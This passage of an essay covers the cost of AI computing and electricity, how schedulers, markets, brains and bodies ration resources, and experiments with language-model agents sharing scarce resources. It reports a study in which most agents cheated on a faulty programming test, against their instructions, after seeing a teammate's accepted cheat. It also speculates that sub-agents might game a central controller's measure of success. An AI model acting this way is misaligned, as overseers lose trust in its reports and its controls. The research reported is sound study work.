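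Meanwhile, total spending on computing has risen sharply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *The finances of AI*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. Sacra, an investment research site, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025.

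The companies that build data centres are spending more too. Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta came to more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $114 billion a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Meta has raised the low end of its spending forecast even though it expects its Muse model to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

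We can't read a price elasticity directly from the growth in AI spending, because the models have improved as unit costs have fallen, and people would presumably buy more tokens from a better model even at the same price. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) is therefore only partly right to call the combination of falling unit costs and rising spending a "classic Jevons Paradox". Price and quality are also hard to separate in the history of light, because gas lamps gave a better light than candles as well as a cheaper one.

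Capital spending is also partly a bet on future demand. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they invested more cash than their businesses brought in. If customers don't appear, some of this investment will look like a mistake rather than evidence of unlimited demand.

For now, though, computing seems to be scarce. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply. Anthropic attributed a fall in its profit margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, which a company would be unlikely to buy if it could easily get cheaper capacity. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a rough estimate that the number of tokens the world can supply is growing three- or fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold.

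Greater efficiency hasn't closed that gap. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the total computing power of its chips grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, but companies were still buying more chips.

### How much free electricity would save

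In Epoch AI's model, a typical American AI data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, with the cost of buildings and equipment spread over their working lives. Servers account for 60 per cent of the total. The model assumes that the equipment runs at 71 per cent of its capacity on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14 per cent to electricity use, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. On these assumptions, the centre uses 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which cost about $590 million.

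| Item | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including their chips | $5.1 billion | 60% |
| Networking, buildings, substations and cables | $2.5 billion | 29% |
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Maintenance, staff, land, taxes and water | $0.3 billion | 4% |

Free electricity would therefore cut the cost of running this data centre by about 7 per cent. A company with a fixed budget could afford 7 or 8 per cent more computing, about as much as it gains in a month from growth in chip capacity.

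Other assumptions give a larger saving. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports that the research firm Bernstein estimates electricity at $1.3 billion a year, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Using that figure in Epoch AI's model would raise electricity's share to 14 per cent. Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026) supposes, for the sake of a calculation, that electricity makes up 25 per cent of OpenAI's cost of serving users, in which case free electricity would still leave three-quarters of that cost.

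AI companies also pay staff, most of whom work outside the data centres. Epoch AI uses press reports to put Anthropic's total costs for 2025 at about $9.7 billion. Computing made up $6.8 billion of this, with $4.1 billion spent on training models and $2.7 billion on running them for customers. The remaining $2.9 billion includes salaries, which the reports don't separate from other costs. If electricity was 7 per cent of the computing costs, it was about 5 per cent of the total.

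If servers cost a tenth as much as they do now, the data centre would cost $3.9 billion a year, and electricity's share would rise from 7 to 15 per cent. Altman predicts that the cost of intelligence will fall to near the cost of electricity, which would require nearly all of the other 93 per cent of today's cost to disappear. Free electricity would reduce that 93 per cent a little, because factories use electricity to make chips, steel and concrete.

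### Why a cheap input can still hold up production

A data centre can't run without electricity, even though electricity is a small share of its cost. Suppose the computing in Epoch AI's example is worth exactly what it costs, $8.5 billion a year. Each of the 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours then supports $1.20 of computing. An owner who had everything except power, and whose servers were therefore idle, would gain by paying up to $1.20 per kilowatt-hour, about 14 times the usual price. This maximum is the shadow price of electricity for that owner.

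Many American developers are in roughly this position while they wait for a connection to the grid. They need transformers, power lines and permission to connect. A lower price per kilowatt-hour would not shorten the queue and might lengthen it by attracting more customers.

These shortages are local, and spare power on another continent is of little use to a data centre in Virginia. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* reports that data centres use about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity but 5 per cent of America's, and identifies the concentration of demand on a few grids as the main difficulty.

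Chinese laboratories, as Musk noted, have the opposite problem. They have enough electricity but too few chips because of American export controls. Free electricity would lower their bills and make older, less efficient chips more worthwhile to run, but it would not give them any additional advanced chips. A government's decision causes this shortage, so it is not evidence of physical scarcity.

Shortages can also arise among a chip's components. Memory accounts for 63 per cent of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's data. A factory with free power and spare capacity to make processors would still need memory to go with them.

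### Salt, water and other things people have enough of

Demand for some cheap goods stopped growing before their price reached zero, because people already had as much as they wanted. An adult eats roughly 10 grams of salt a day, and few people would put more on their food if supermarkets gave salt away. Many British households pay a fixed charge for water, so using more costs them nothing, but they still turn off the tap after a shower.

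Lighting in British homes may be close to this point. The UK government's *Lighting Report* compared the power of bulbs with the hours people kept them on, and found no sign that households with low-energy bulbs used them for longer. Once a room is bright enough for people to see what they are doing, more light is a nuisance. But lighting for buildings and outdoor areas still made up about 8 per cent of the world's electricity demand in 2024, according to the IEA, even though a typical LED produces five times as much light per watt as a halogen lamp.

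In these cases, the limit on use comes from the size of the job, not from the material. The body can use only so much salt, and a bath holds only so much water. But most salt in the United States goes on icy roads or into chemical plants, where people use it by the tonne because it is cheap. A farmer with free water could irrigate another field, even one uphill if energy were cheap enough to pump the water there.

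Computing is an input to many other things, so it resembles the farmer's water more than the water in the bath. Epoch AI also gives a reason why a larger supply of computing might make each unit more useful. A company with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of its model and also use twice as much computing to train a better one. If doubling the training computing makes each copy twice as productive, total output rises fourfold. Eventually, further training stops improving performance on a given task. Until then, computing may not follow the usual path to satiation, in which each extra unit is worth less than the last.

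All these examples concern human demand, even when a company is buying the computing. People have limited waking hours and can read only so many answers. AI agents that act without waiting for a person weaken that limit, and a superintelligent system pursuing its own goals might not have it at all. But if its only goal were to look after a fixed number of people, its demand would more likely level off, like demand for salt and bathwater, than keep growing as demand for lighting did in the Victorian era.

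Most of these price falls were also gradual. British towns had two centuries to open shops, run factories and hold classes at night, and income and population grew over the same period. If energy became almost free within a few years, demand might grow slowly at first because nobody would have built the machines to use it yet. The delay would be much shorter for a system that could design and build those machines quickly. Fouquet and Pearson warn against relying too heavily on past trends to forecast energy use, because new technologies can create demand and saturation can stop it from growing.

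## How computer systems and living bodies ration resources among their parts

Demand for computing has stayed ahead of supply even as computing has become cheaper, so operators of large shared computers have always had to decide whose programs run first. In 1988, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed leaving that decision to a market inside the machine.

### Programs that bid and pay rent

*Markets and Computation* describes programs that hold money, buy processor time and memory from the machine's owner, and charge the programs or people they serve. Miller and Drexler call this *agoric computing*, after the agora, the ancient Greek marketplace. The end user ultimately pays for everything. If that user also owns the machine, the money circulates inside it and serves only to show which work is worth the resources it takes.

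Their companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, explains how to auction processor time. A processor runs one program at a time for a very short turn. If each turn were simply sold to the highest bidder, a program that bid too low might wait forever, because it can't raise its bid while it isn't running. Miller and Drexler compare this to auctioning "wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd". In their design, a program can put its bid on an "escalator", which raises the bid automatically while the program waits. The highest bidder gets the turn and pays the amount of the second-highest bid.

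Suppose three programs share a processor and bid for each turn on it. A video call always bids 7. A backup is on an escalator, so its bid starts at 0 and rises by 2 each turn. An indexer, which catalogues files for searching, always bids 3.

| Turn | Video call's bid | Backup's bid | Indexer's bid | Winner | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 3 | Video call | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 | Video call | 3 |
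| 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 | Video call | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 | Video call | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 3 | Backup | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 0 | 3 | Video call | 3 |

The backup runs on the fifth turn, and its bid then returns to 0. The indexer never runs, which is the problem escalators are meant to solve. The price of each turn is the bid of the program that would otherwise have run, so it approximates the turn's opportunity cost.

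Because the winner pays the second-highest bid, a program also gains nothing by bidding less than a turn is worth to it. If the video call bid only 5, it would pay the same as before for the first three turns but lose the fourth, which was worth 7 to it and cost 6. A program pays nothing when no other program needs the processor.

In Miller and Drexler's scheme, programs rent memory from landlord programs, which own the storage and charge a rate set by auction. A program that can't pay loses its place. This would clear away some unused files that ordinary methods can miss. Suppose three companies' machines each store a file that refers to the next one in a circle, and nobody uses any of them. Each file looks necessary because another refers to it. But none of them has any income, so all three would soon be unable to pay rent and would lose their storage.

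Miller and Drexler expected small programs to group into centrally planned "firms" rather than each trade separately, forming "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". They reasoned, as Coase did about companies, that accounting and negotiation use resources.

### Why few people built such markets

In 1968 the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described an auction at Harvard in which users bid for time on a shared machine with an invented currency. More important projects received more of the currency. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues wrote in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (2005) that interest in such schemes soon faded because they were complicated for what they achieved, most users cooperated, and one organisation usually controlled the machine. In 1988 Miller and Drexler had given a similar explanation for the lack of computing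 markets, but they expected markets to become worthwhile as systems grew.

By 2005, PlanetLab, a network of machines that research institutions around the world shared for experiments, had demand many times its capacity, many separate owners and no committee that could rank every job. It seemed well suited to a market, and Shneidman and colleagues favoured one, but they found many obstacles. Memory is useless without some processor time, so users would have to bid for bundles of resources. They would also have to predict their needs minutes or days ahead, and decide what four hours of computing is worth a week before a conference deadline. Invented currencies tend to go wrong because heavy users run out, other users hoard, and each newcomer's starting credit causes inflation. Real money would avoid much of this, but researchers disliked the idea of losing a turn to richer colleagues.

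Shneidman and colleagues wanted computing markets to succeed, and they report no trial in which one failed. They say that earlier markets never had real field testing. The rarity of these markets is therefore better evidence of whether people thought them worth the trouble than of how well they would work.

Dai once found agoric computing exciting but later wondered whether monopoly was the reason it never became widespread. Suppose one program holds a large table of data and answers questions from it. Keeping a single copy saves memory but leaves the program without competitors, so if it seeks profit, it will charge more than an answer costs to produce. Other programs then do without the data or store past answers themselves, which wastes memory. A programmer could solve this by merging the table with the programs that use it. But the merged program would have a monopoly over its own customers,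 so the same reasoning would lead to further merging until the whole system was one agent.

Readers on a forum offered other explanations. One answered that monopoly troubles markets of every kind, so it can't explain why they are rarer inside computers than elsewhere. Another blamed security, since software that handles money needs far more protection than most programs have. A third worried that markets could damage cooperation that already exists, and mentioned a university that charged its departments rent for rooms, some of which then stood empty. (Somebody asked, reasonably, why the rent hadn't fallen.)

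The most convincing replies are that programs have no preferences except those their programmers give them, and that most software comes from teams that already cooperate, so a market has few conflicts of interest to settle. This fits what Shneidman and colleagues say about the 1960s, as well as the success of computing markets between companies, whose interests do diverge. Amazon's cloud service has sold computing at $0.00001667 per gigabyte of memory per second, a price a program can take into account when deciding how much to use.

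### Schedulers, quotas and priorities

Inside a single company, engineers mostly use schedulers, programs that assign work to machines by rule. Google's Borg, which Abhishek Verma and colleagues described in 2015, is among the best documented. It divides Google's machines into groups with a median size of about 10,000 and assigns them work ranging from web search to experimental calculations.

A team that wants to run a job states how much processor time, memory and disk space each task needs, and gives the job a priority. Borg immediately rejects the job if it exceeds the team's quota, the amount the team may use at that priority over a period of months. Otherwise, the scheduler goes through the waiting tasks from highest to lowest priority, finds machines with enough room for each, and chooses among them by a score. If a machine lacks room for a higher-priority task, Borg can stop lower-priority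 ones there and put them back in the queue. Tasks that serve users can't displace each other, because one displacement might set off a chain of others.

Verma and colleagues calculated that a typical group would need 20 to 30 per cent more machines if user-facing work did not share them with other work. Borg saves this hardware without any rivalry between the tasks, which have no stake in whether they run.

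The teams do have a stake. They buy quota from internal budgets, with higher prices for higher priorities, and many buy more than they need as insurance against future shortages. Google responds by giving every team free, unlimited quota at the lowest priority. This shows that a resource can be free to everyone and still be scarce, because more important work often fills the machines and teams can't use their free quota.

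### How AI companies divide their computing

AI companies have to divide their chips between developing new models and running existing ones for customers. The table compares Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic with figures from documents that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published before selling shares. The OpenAI row combines Epoch AI's estimate of the company's research and development computing with a press figure for serving customers, which appears in Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending.

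| Company and period | Research and development | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The computing set aside for research must also be divided. In 2024, only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing went to the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and other work. Epoch AI estimates that 40 per cent of OpenAI's computing served users in 2025, so research's share had probably fallen to about 60 per cent. Comparable figures for 2026 are hard to find. Sacra notes that the computing expense Anthropic reports for 2026 covers more than serving customers.

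Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the logic to Patel in February 2026, using round numbers that he said were not Anthropic's. A company pays $100 billion a year for computing and plans to use half for research. The other half brings in $150 billion from customers, for a profit of $50 billion. If demand is higher than expected, chips move from research to customers and profit rises. If demand is lower, research gets more chips but the company may lose money. The company chooses in advance how much computing to buy, and demand then largely determines how much goes to research and how much to customers.

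Patel asked why a company that expected rapid progress wouldn't put more than half of its resources into research. Amodei answered that raising the share from 50 to 70 per cent would give researchers only 1.4 times as much computing, and that the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. This is Omohundro's resource balance principle applied to a company.

Serving customers and training also support each other over time. Dylan Patel, a chip-industry analyst, says a company might spend $10 on serving customers, earn $50, and put the profit into training. But more money hasn't ended the shortage. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, still said in June that the world wouldn't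 have enough computing to meet all the demand. Some of the shortage comes from financial caution, since Amodei thinks a company that buys too much too early could go bankrupt.

Teams that share computing sometimes compete for it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing it had secured to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received it. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and five people familiar with its work supported his account. Leike thought safety had taken second place to "shiny products". If so, the dispute was partly about the company's purpose, and scheduling computing work more efficiently would not have resolved it.

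### The brain's energy budget

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest, or roughly 20 watts. Mental effort, such as doing a hard sum, raises energy use in some regions by a few per cent but hardly changes the total.

Signalling between nerve cells uses much of the brain's energy. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie divided the energy available to the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, by the energy needed for one nerve impulse. He found that the average cell had enough energy for only about one impulse every six seconds. An active cell may fire a hundred times as often, so perhaps only 1 per cent of cells can be very active at once. The estimate relies on measurements in rodents and could be off by several times, but even a tenfold error would leave most of the cortex fairly quiet.

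Blood flow in the brain follows activity. When a patch of cortex becomes active, its nerve cells and their neighbours release substances such as nitric oxide, which relax the muscle around small arteries. The arteries widen, and within a couple of seconds more blood brings more oxygen and sugar. No part of the brain has to plan the supply for the whole. The chemical signal plays a role that Hayek attributed to prices, because it lets the artery respond to a local need without information about its cause.

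Attention also shifts energy use between brain regions. In 2020, Merit Bruckmaier and colleagues at University College London used infrared light to track an enzyme that cells use to produce energy. As a visual task became harder, energy use rose in the regions processing what people attended to and fell in those processing what they ignored.

The brain saves even more energy when food is scarce. Zahid Padamsey and colleagues reported in 2022 that when mice had eaten too little for some weeks, cells in their visual cortex used 29 per cent less energy on the currents that carry incoming signals. The cells fired as often as before but less precisely, so the mice were worse at telling similar patterns apart. Giving the mice leptin, a hormone that normally indicates how much fat the body has stored, restored the precision, which shows that the brain was responding to a signal about the body's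 reserves.

Extra food does not raise a well-fed person's brain from its usual 20 watts or so to 40, because blood vessels, heat removal and the cells' own machinery also limit its power use. The brain therefore still has to ration energy among its parts when food is plentiful.

None of this requires rivalry between nerve cells, which don't divide once mature and so leave no descendants. They come closest to competing before birth, when the body makes far more of them than it will keep. About half of the cells that connect the spinal cord to muscles die, largely because they don't get enough of the substances that keep them alive. Like the processor auction, this competition serves a common purpose, since it matches the number of nerve cells to the muscle they have to control.

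### Cancer

Other cells do divide, which lets them compete in a different way. Nearly every cell in a body descends from one fertilised egg and carries almost the same genes. A liver cell's descendants die with the body, so its genes can reach the next generation only through the copies in eggs or sperm. Natural selection between bodies therefore favours genes that make liver cells useful to the body.

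Selection within one body can instead favour cells that compete with their neighbours. Each cell division introduces a few copying errors. An error that makes a cell divide more often than its neighbours gives it more descendants, and some of these pick up further errors with the same effect. In 1976 the cancer researcher Peter Nowell described tumours as the product of this kind of evolution. Thirty doublings turn one cell into a billion, which is a lump of about a gram. Many tumours take up sugar unusually fast and release signals that make new blood vessels grow towards them, using a system by which healthy tissue obtains blood. The result resembles competition between parties with different ends, although cells have no aims.

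A tumour's lineage usually dies with its host. A few cancers outlive their hosts, including one that passes between dogs when they mate. All of that cancer's cells descend from a single dog that lived several thousand years ago.

Bodies have several defences against cancer. A gene called *TP53* stops a damaged cell from dividing or triggers its death. Most human cells can divide only about 50 times before the ends of their chromosomes become too short. The gut sheds most of its lining every few days, along with any mutations in it, and the immune system kills some abnormal cells.

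These defences can keep up with body size. An elephant weighs about 200,000 times as much as a mouse and has far more cells that could become cancerous, but its risk of dying of cancer is nowhere near 200,000 times as high. A 2022 study by Orsolya Vincze and colleagues found almost no relation between the size of a mammal species and its risk of dying of cancer in zoos. One reason may be that elephants have about 20 versions of *TP53* where humans have one. A system with more parts has more places where conflict can start, but conflict need not become more common if control also improves.

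### Genes that spread at the body's expense

Conflict can also arise between genes. An animal has two copies of most genes and normally passes each copy to half of its offspring. *Selfish genetic elements* are stretches of DNA that get passed to more than their normal share of offspring, even if they harm the animal. The name describes this effect and doesn't imply intention.

The *t* haplotype in house mice is a well-studied example. It damages the sperm that lack it, so a male with one copy often passes it to 90 per cent or more of his young. Mice with two copies usually die before birth or, if male, are sterile.

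A short calculation shows how such an element can spread. Let *k* be the share of a carrier's offspring that inherit it, and *s* the fraction of offspring that the carrier loses because of it. If the element is rare and works the same way in both sexes, it becomes more common when

2*k*(1 − *s*) > 1.

Under fair inheritance, a carrier passes a genetic element to half its offspring (*k* = 0.5), and any harm to carriers makes the element decline. If *k* is 0.9, the element can spread even while reducing its carriers' offspring by up to 44 per cent. The *t* haplotype has this advantage only in males, which lowers the limit to about 29 per cent. Fair inheritance therefore does much to prevent genes from spreading at the expense of the body they share, because a gene can then spread only by helping its carriers or their relatives.

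Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, have a few genes of their own. In most animals and plants, these genes are inherited only from the mother, so pollen doesn't pass them on. In thyme and many other plants, some mitochondrial genes prevent the plant from making pollen, which can leave it more resources for seeds. Pollen does pass on genes from the cell's nucleus, and some of these restore pollen production. Because the two sets of genes are inherited differently, they shift the plant's resources toward different uses.

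Inheritance from one parent, though, prevents the mother's and father's mitochondria from mixing in one cell, where those that copied themselves fastest could take over even if they produced little energy. Mitochondria have also lost the ability to multiply without the nucleus. Human mitochondria retain 37 genes, while the nucleus holds more than a thousand that they need, including those for copying their DNA.

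### Whether plentiful food ends these conflicts

More food doesn't stop cancer and may encourage it. Excess body fat raises the risk of at least 13 kinds of cancer. In a long experiment at the University of Wisconsin, monkeys that ate about 30 per cent less than usual developed half as many cancers, though the numbers were small. Hormones such as insulin probably explain much of the effect, so the results don't mean that tumours are simply short of food. But hunger is unlikely to cause the conflict between a tumour and the body, because eating well doesn't reduce it.

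Selfish genetic elements are even less affected by the food supply because they gain by displacing an alternative. A well-fed mouse may have twice as many young, but each still inherits only one of its father's two copies of a chromosome. However many young there are, the *t* haplotype, a selfish element in mice, can reach a larger share of them only by displacing the other copy. This contest resembles the one over positional goods.

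Plentiful food can prevent conflict in some cases. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* lives in soil as separate cells while it has bacteria to eat. When food runs out, thousands of cells gather into a stalk with spores on top. Roughly a fifth of them form the stalk and die, while the rest become spores that may spread to a better place. Some strains contribute less than their share to the stalk and more to the spores. If the cells had enough bacteria, they would stay separate and this conflict would not arise.

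### What carries over to designed systems

All these systems ration resources, from a single processor to a mouse's brain. Parts become rivals when one can multiply at the expense of the others, as a tumour can, or benefit in a way that the whole does not, as a Google team does when it hoards quota. The theoretical case for a unified mind assumes that an AI's parts would not do either of these things.

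Borg uses one scheduler to divide thousands of machines among tasks, without a market. This is good evidence that central scheduling could work in a superintelligent system whose parts are ordinary programs. A sub-agent with its own objective would be more like the teams that use Borg, and could exaggerate its needs as they do. Borg also manages machines that are close together, so its success is only weak evidence that one scheduler could manage a swarm in which a message takes half an hour to arrive.

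The brain is a poor guide to how an energy limit would affect a superintelligent system, because evolution had to fit the brain into a skull and cool it with blood, and an engineer would face neither constraint. It is more useful as an example of allocation by local signals, which would remain useful when a central controller was too far away or too busy to allocate resources itself.

Cancer requires parts that differ, that pass their differences to their copies, and that leave more or fewer copies because of those differences. A designed system could nearly eliminate the copying errors that start it. If the system checked each copy with a 256-bit checksum, a short code computed from a file, a randomly damaged copy would have about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of passing, whereas a human cell makes new mutations almost every time it divides. But copies that learn as they work would still come to differ,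 and they might pass what they learned to the next copies. To keep those differences from spreading merely because they help a part copy itself, the system could let only a central process make copies, much as the nucleus controls the copying of mitochondria.

Unlike a tumour, however, an intelligent sub-agent could study the defences against it. It might persuade the central process that it deserved more copies, or find a flaw in how that process measured success. The body's defences also evolved through many failures, and we see only the lineages that survived. A superintelligent system would have no such history, although it could test its controls on small groups of its parts before it grew.

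## Experiments with AI agents that share limited resources

Researchers can already run small versions of such tests on AI agents. They can copy an agent exactly, change its goal or its supplies, and rerun the same situation, which nobody can do with a human society. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested whether agents overuse a shared resource when it is scarce and stop when it is plentiful. In most of them, the agents did, although much of the overuse looks more like poor coordination than rivalry.

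### Seven agents and a hidden capacity

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven small language models share a resource that only some of them can use at once, as electric cars might share a few charging points. The models are versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT with 124 to 410 million parameters. The largest models today have thousands of times as many.

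In each round, every agent either tries to use the resource or holds back. If attempts don't exceed the capacity *C*, each agent that tried gains a point and each that held back loses one. If they exceed *C*, the resource overloads and the scores are reversed. The agents don't know the capacity or the number of agents.

Each model sees only how many agents tried in recent rounds, and predicts the next number. The experimenter's code adds up the probabilities that the model gives to the numbers from 0 to *C*. This sum, *f*, is the model's forecast of the chance that there will be room. The agent then tries with probability

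*pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*),

where *p* is the agent's disposition, a number from 0 to 1. If the forecast is 0.2, an agent with *p* = 1 follows it and tries 20 per cent of the time, while an agent with *p* = 0 does the opposite and tries 80 per cent of the time.

Johnson compares five kinds of population:

1. Agents that flip independent coins, each trying with probability *C*/7.
2. Identical models that learn, by adjusting *p* in response to their scores.
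3. Different models that don't learn.
4. Different models that learn.
5. Different models that learn and also form groups, which Johnson calls tribes. Agents join others with a similar *p* and leave if their loyalty falls too low.

Johnson calculated the results for the first two mathematically and simulated the other three, with 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity from 1 to 6. The table shows how often coin flips overload the resource, based on the binomial formula, and compares the models that learn.

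| Capacity | Overload with coin flips | Overload with different models that learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | Far higher: 91.5% with groups |
| 2 | 32% | Higher, but groups reduce it by 11.9 percentage points |
| 3 | 35% | Higher, but groups still reduce it |
| 4 | 36% | Lower |
| 5 | 36% | Near zero, usually a little higher with groups |
| 6 | 34% | Near zero, usually a little higher with groups |

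When capacity was short, identical models that learned did worst, because all seven agents could end up moving together. Different models that did not learn ranked in the middle. The ranking reversed when capacity was about half the number of agents, and it reversed at about the same ratio in further runs with 11 and 15 agents.

Johnson attributes the crossover to group size. The seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner. Three agents trying to use a resource at the same time overload it if it has room for two, but not if it has room for four. Groups helped when capacity was short because they also limit how much demand varies. If each group moves as a block, the variance in demand is proportional to 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 7² = 49 when all seven move together.

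Some of these results are less striking than they look. The coin flips did well because the designer set their odds using both the capacity and the number of agents. The identical cheap software that Johnson recommends for a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations would therefore need both numbers. With groups, an average of only three or four agents tried to use the resource even when there was room for six, so they avoided overload partly by leaving capacity unused.

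The paper also reports that some agents "profit handsomely" from scarcity. At a capacity of 1, the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2 per cent of rounds in the populations with groups. But the resource was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, and in those rounds an agent could win only by not using it. At least nine-tenths of these agents' wins must have come that way. The agents were competing to predict what the others would do, which is different from competing for electricity they all need.

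### Changing only the energy supply

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of plentiful energy more directly. Four copies of one model each manage an electricity user that has surplus power by day and needs 10 kilowatt-hours at night. After using its own surplus, each user still needs 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night from a shared store, or 11 for all four. The store refills fastest when it is half full, and the researchers varied only the speed of refilling.

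In the prompt, the researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity service going and warned that heavy use of the store could reduce what was available later. They didn't ask the agents to cooperate, and the agents couldn't communicate. The researchers tested three models, with ten runs of 24 rounds in each condition. The table shows how far below half full the store was, on average over the run.

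| Most the store can regain per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

The agents preserved the shared energy store when it refilled fast enough to meet their needs, and drained it when it didn't. At the slowest refill rate, the store ran practically empty in 29 of 30 runs. Yet the agents together needed to save only about 1.8 kilowatt-hours a night, less than 5 per cent of their total demand, and they could switch off some of that demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a single planner could have kept the store at least half full.

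Selfishness alone doesn't explain the failure. In a further calculation, four perfectly selfish users also preserved the store if they valued each round's service at 95 per cent of the previous round's. At 90 per cent, they drained it about as badly as the AI agents did. The agents therefore behaved as if they were impatient, though the cause may have been poor planning. Letting them reason longer cut Gemini's shortfall from 45.5 to 10.2 per cent but didn't help the other two models.

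These results support the claim that plentiful energy ends overuse, but only for agents whose demand stays fixed. In another version, the store could regain up to 13.5 kilowatt-hours a round, nearly as much as in the most plentiful condition, but the agents' needs had grown to 16.2. Overuse continued, and the average shortfall was 63 to 72 per cent, worse than in any condition in the table.

### Shared goals

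In theory, parts of a system that share one objective have no reason to compete. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving five small language models the goal of maximising either their own energy or the group's total. Each agent spends energy on every token it generates and earns energy by answering exam questions, called jobs. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down unless another donates some. Agents that solve the same job split the reward, so choosing the same job usually wastes effort.

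The experiment normally charged larger models more per token. One variant removed this surcharge, which cut the price of tokens by between a half and two-thirds. Other variants halved the number of jobs or stopped the agents from discussing their plans. The table gives the average number of clashes over jobs per 30-round run, with five runs in each condition.

| Condition | Clashes when maximising own energy | Clashes when maximising the group's energy |
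|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.8 | 8.6 |
| Cheaper tokens | 19.2 | 20.0 |
| Half as many jobs | 17.2 | 10.0 |
| No discussion | 21.0 | 21.4 |

With cheaper tokens, agents no longer shut down, but there were more clashes, partly because all five agents stayed active throughout. Clashes per hundred attempts at a job rose only from about 12 to 13 among agents with individual goals, but from about 9 to 13 among those with a shared goal. Hansen and colleagues suggest that agents with plenty of energy had less reason to avoid clashes.

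Agents with a shared goal wanted the same outcome, but they still clashed because they chose their jobs without knowing what the others had decided. Discussion helped them more than the shared goal did by itself. The shared goal had a clearer effect on donations. In the standard condition, agents with individual goals never donated, while one agent with the shared goal used 29 per cent of its actions to donate. Sabotage was rare even when agents gave up little to do it. One model used it four times, and only when it had an individual goal.

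### Copies and mixed teams

Copies of the same model do not necessarily share a goal. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed five copies of a model in a simulated orchard and scored each copy on the apples it ate. A picked apple regrows only while others hang nearby, so an orchard picked bare never recovers. The researchers tested eight models this way, with five trials on each of three maps.

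Every team used up its orchard. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 made theirs last longest because they waited for apples to regrow. But from the third trial on, almost all of them wrote in their notes that restraint was no use, since the others would strip the trees anyway. The others were copies of the same model, though the prompt didn't include this information. Copies of Omohundro's chess robot could have the same problem.

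In a mixed team of five models, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard disappeared as quickly as it did for teams of the weaker models. Claude couldn't stop the other four from eating any apples it left. In a second game, apples grew only if somebody cleaned a river, which one agent could do for everyone. Claude went on cleaning after two of the other models had almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any team of copies except Claude's, but Claude earned far less than it did among its copies. With only three maps per model, the exact rankings are uncertain.

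Copies with the same instructions can also behave differently because of what they read. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. With the same models and weights, 4 per cent of agents cheated when the shared record showed only honest work by teammates, and 94 per cent cheated when it showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The experiment involved no scarce resource, so it isn't evidence about rivalry. But a system that relied on its copies to behave alike would also have to control what they learned from each other.

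### Markets for AI agents

A market is one way to divide resources among agents with different goals. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose giving every user's AI agent the same amount of a special currency, which the agents would use to bid for computing power, data and priority in the task queue. The proposal borrows a standard of fairness from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that nobody should prefer another person's share, including any unspent money, to their own.

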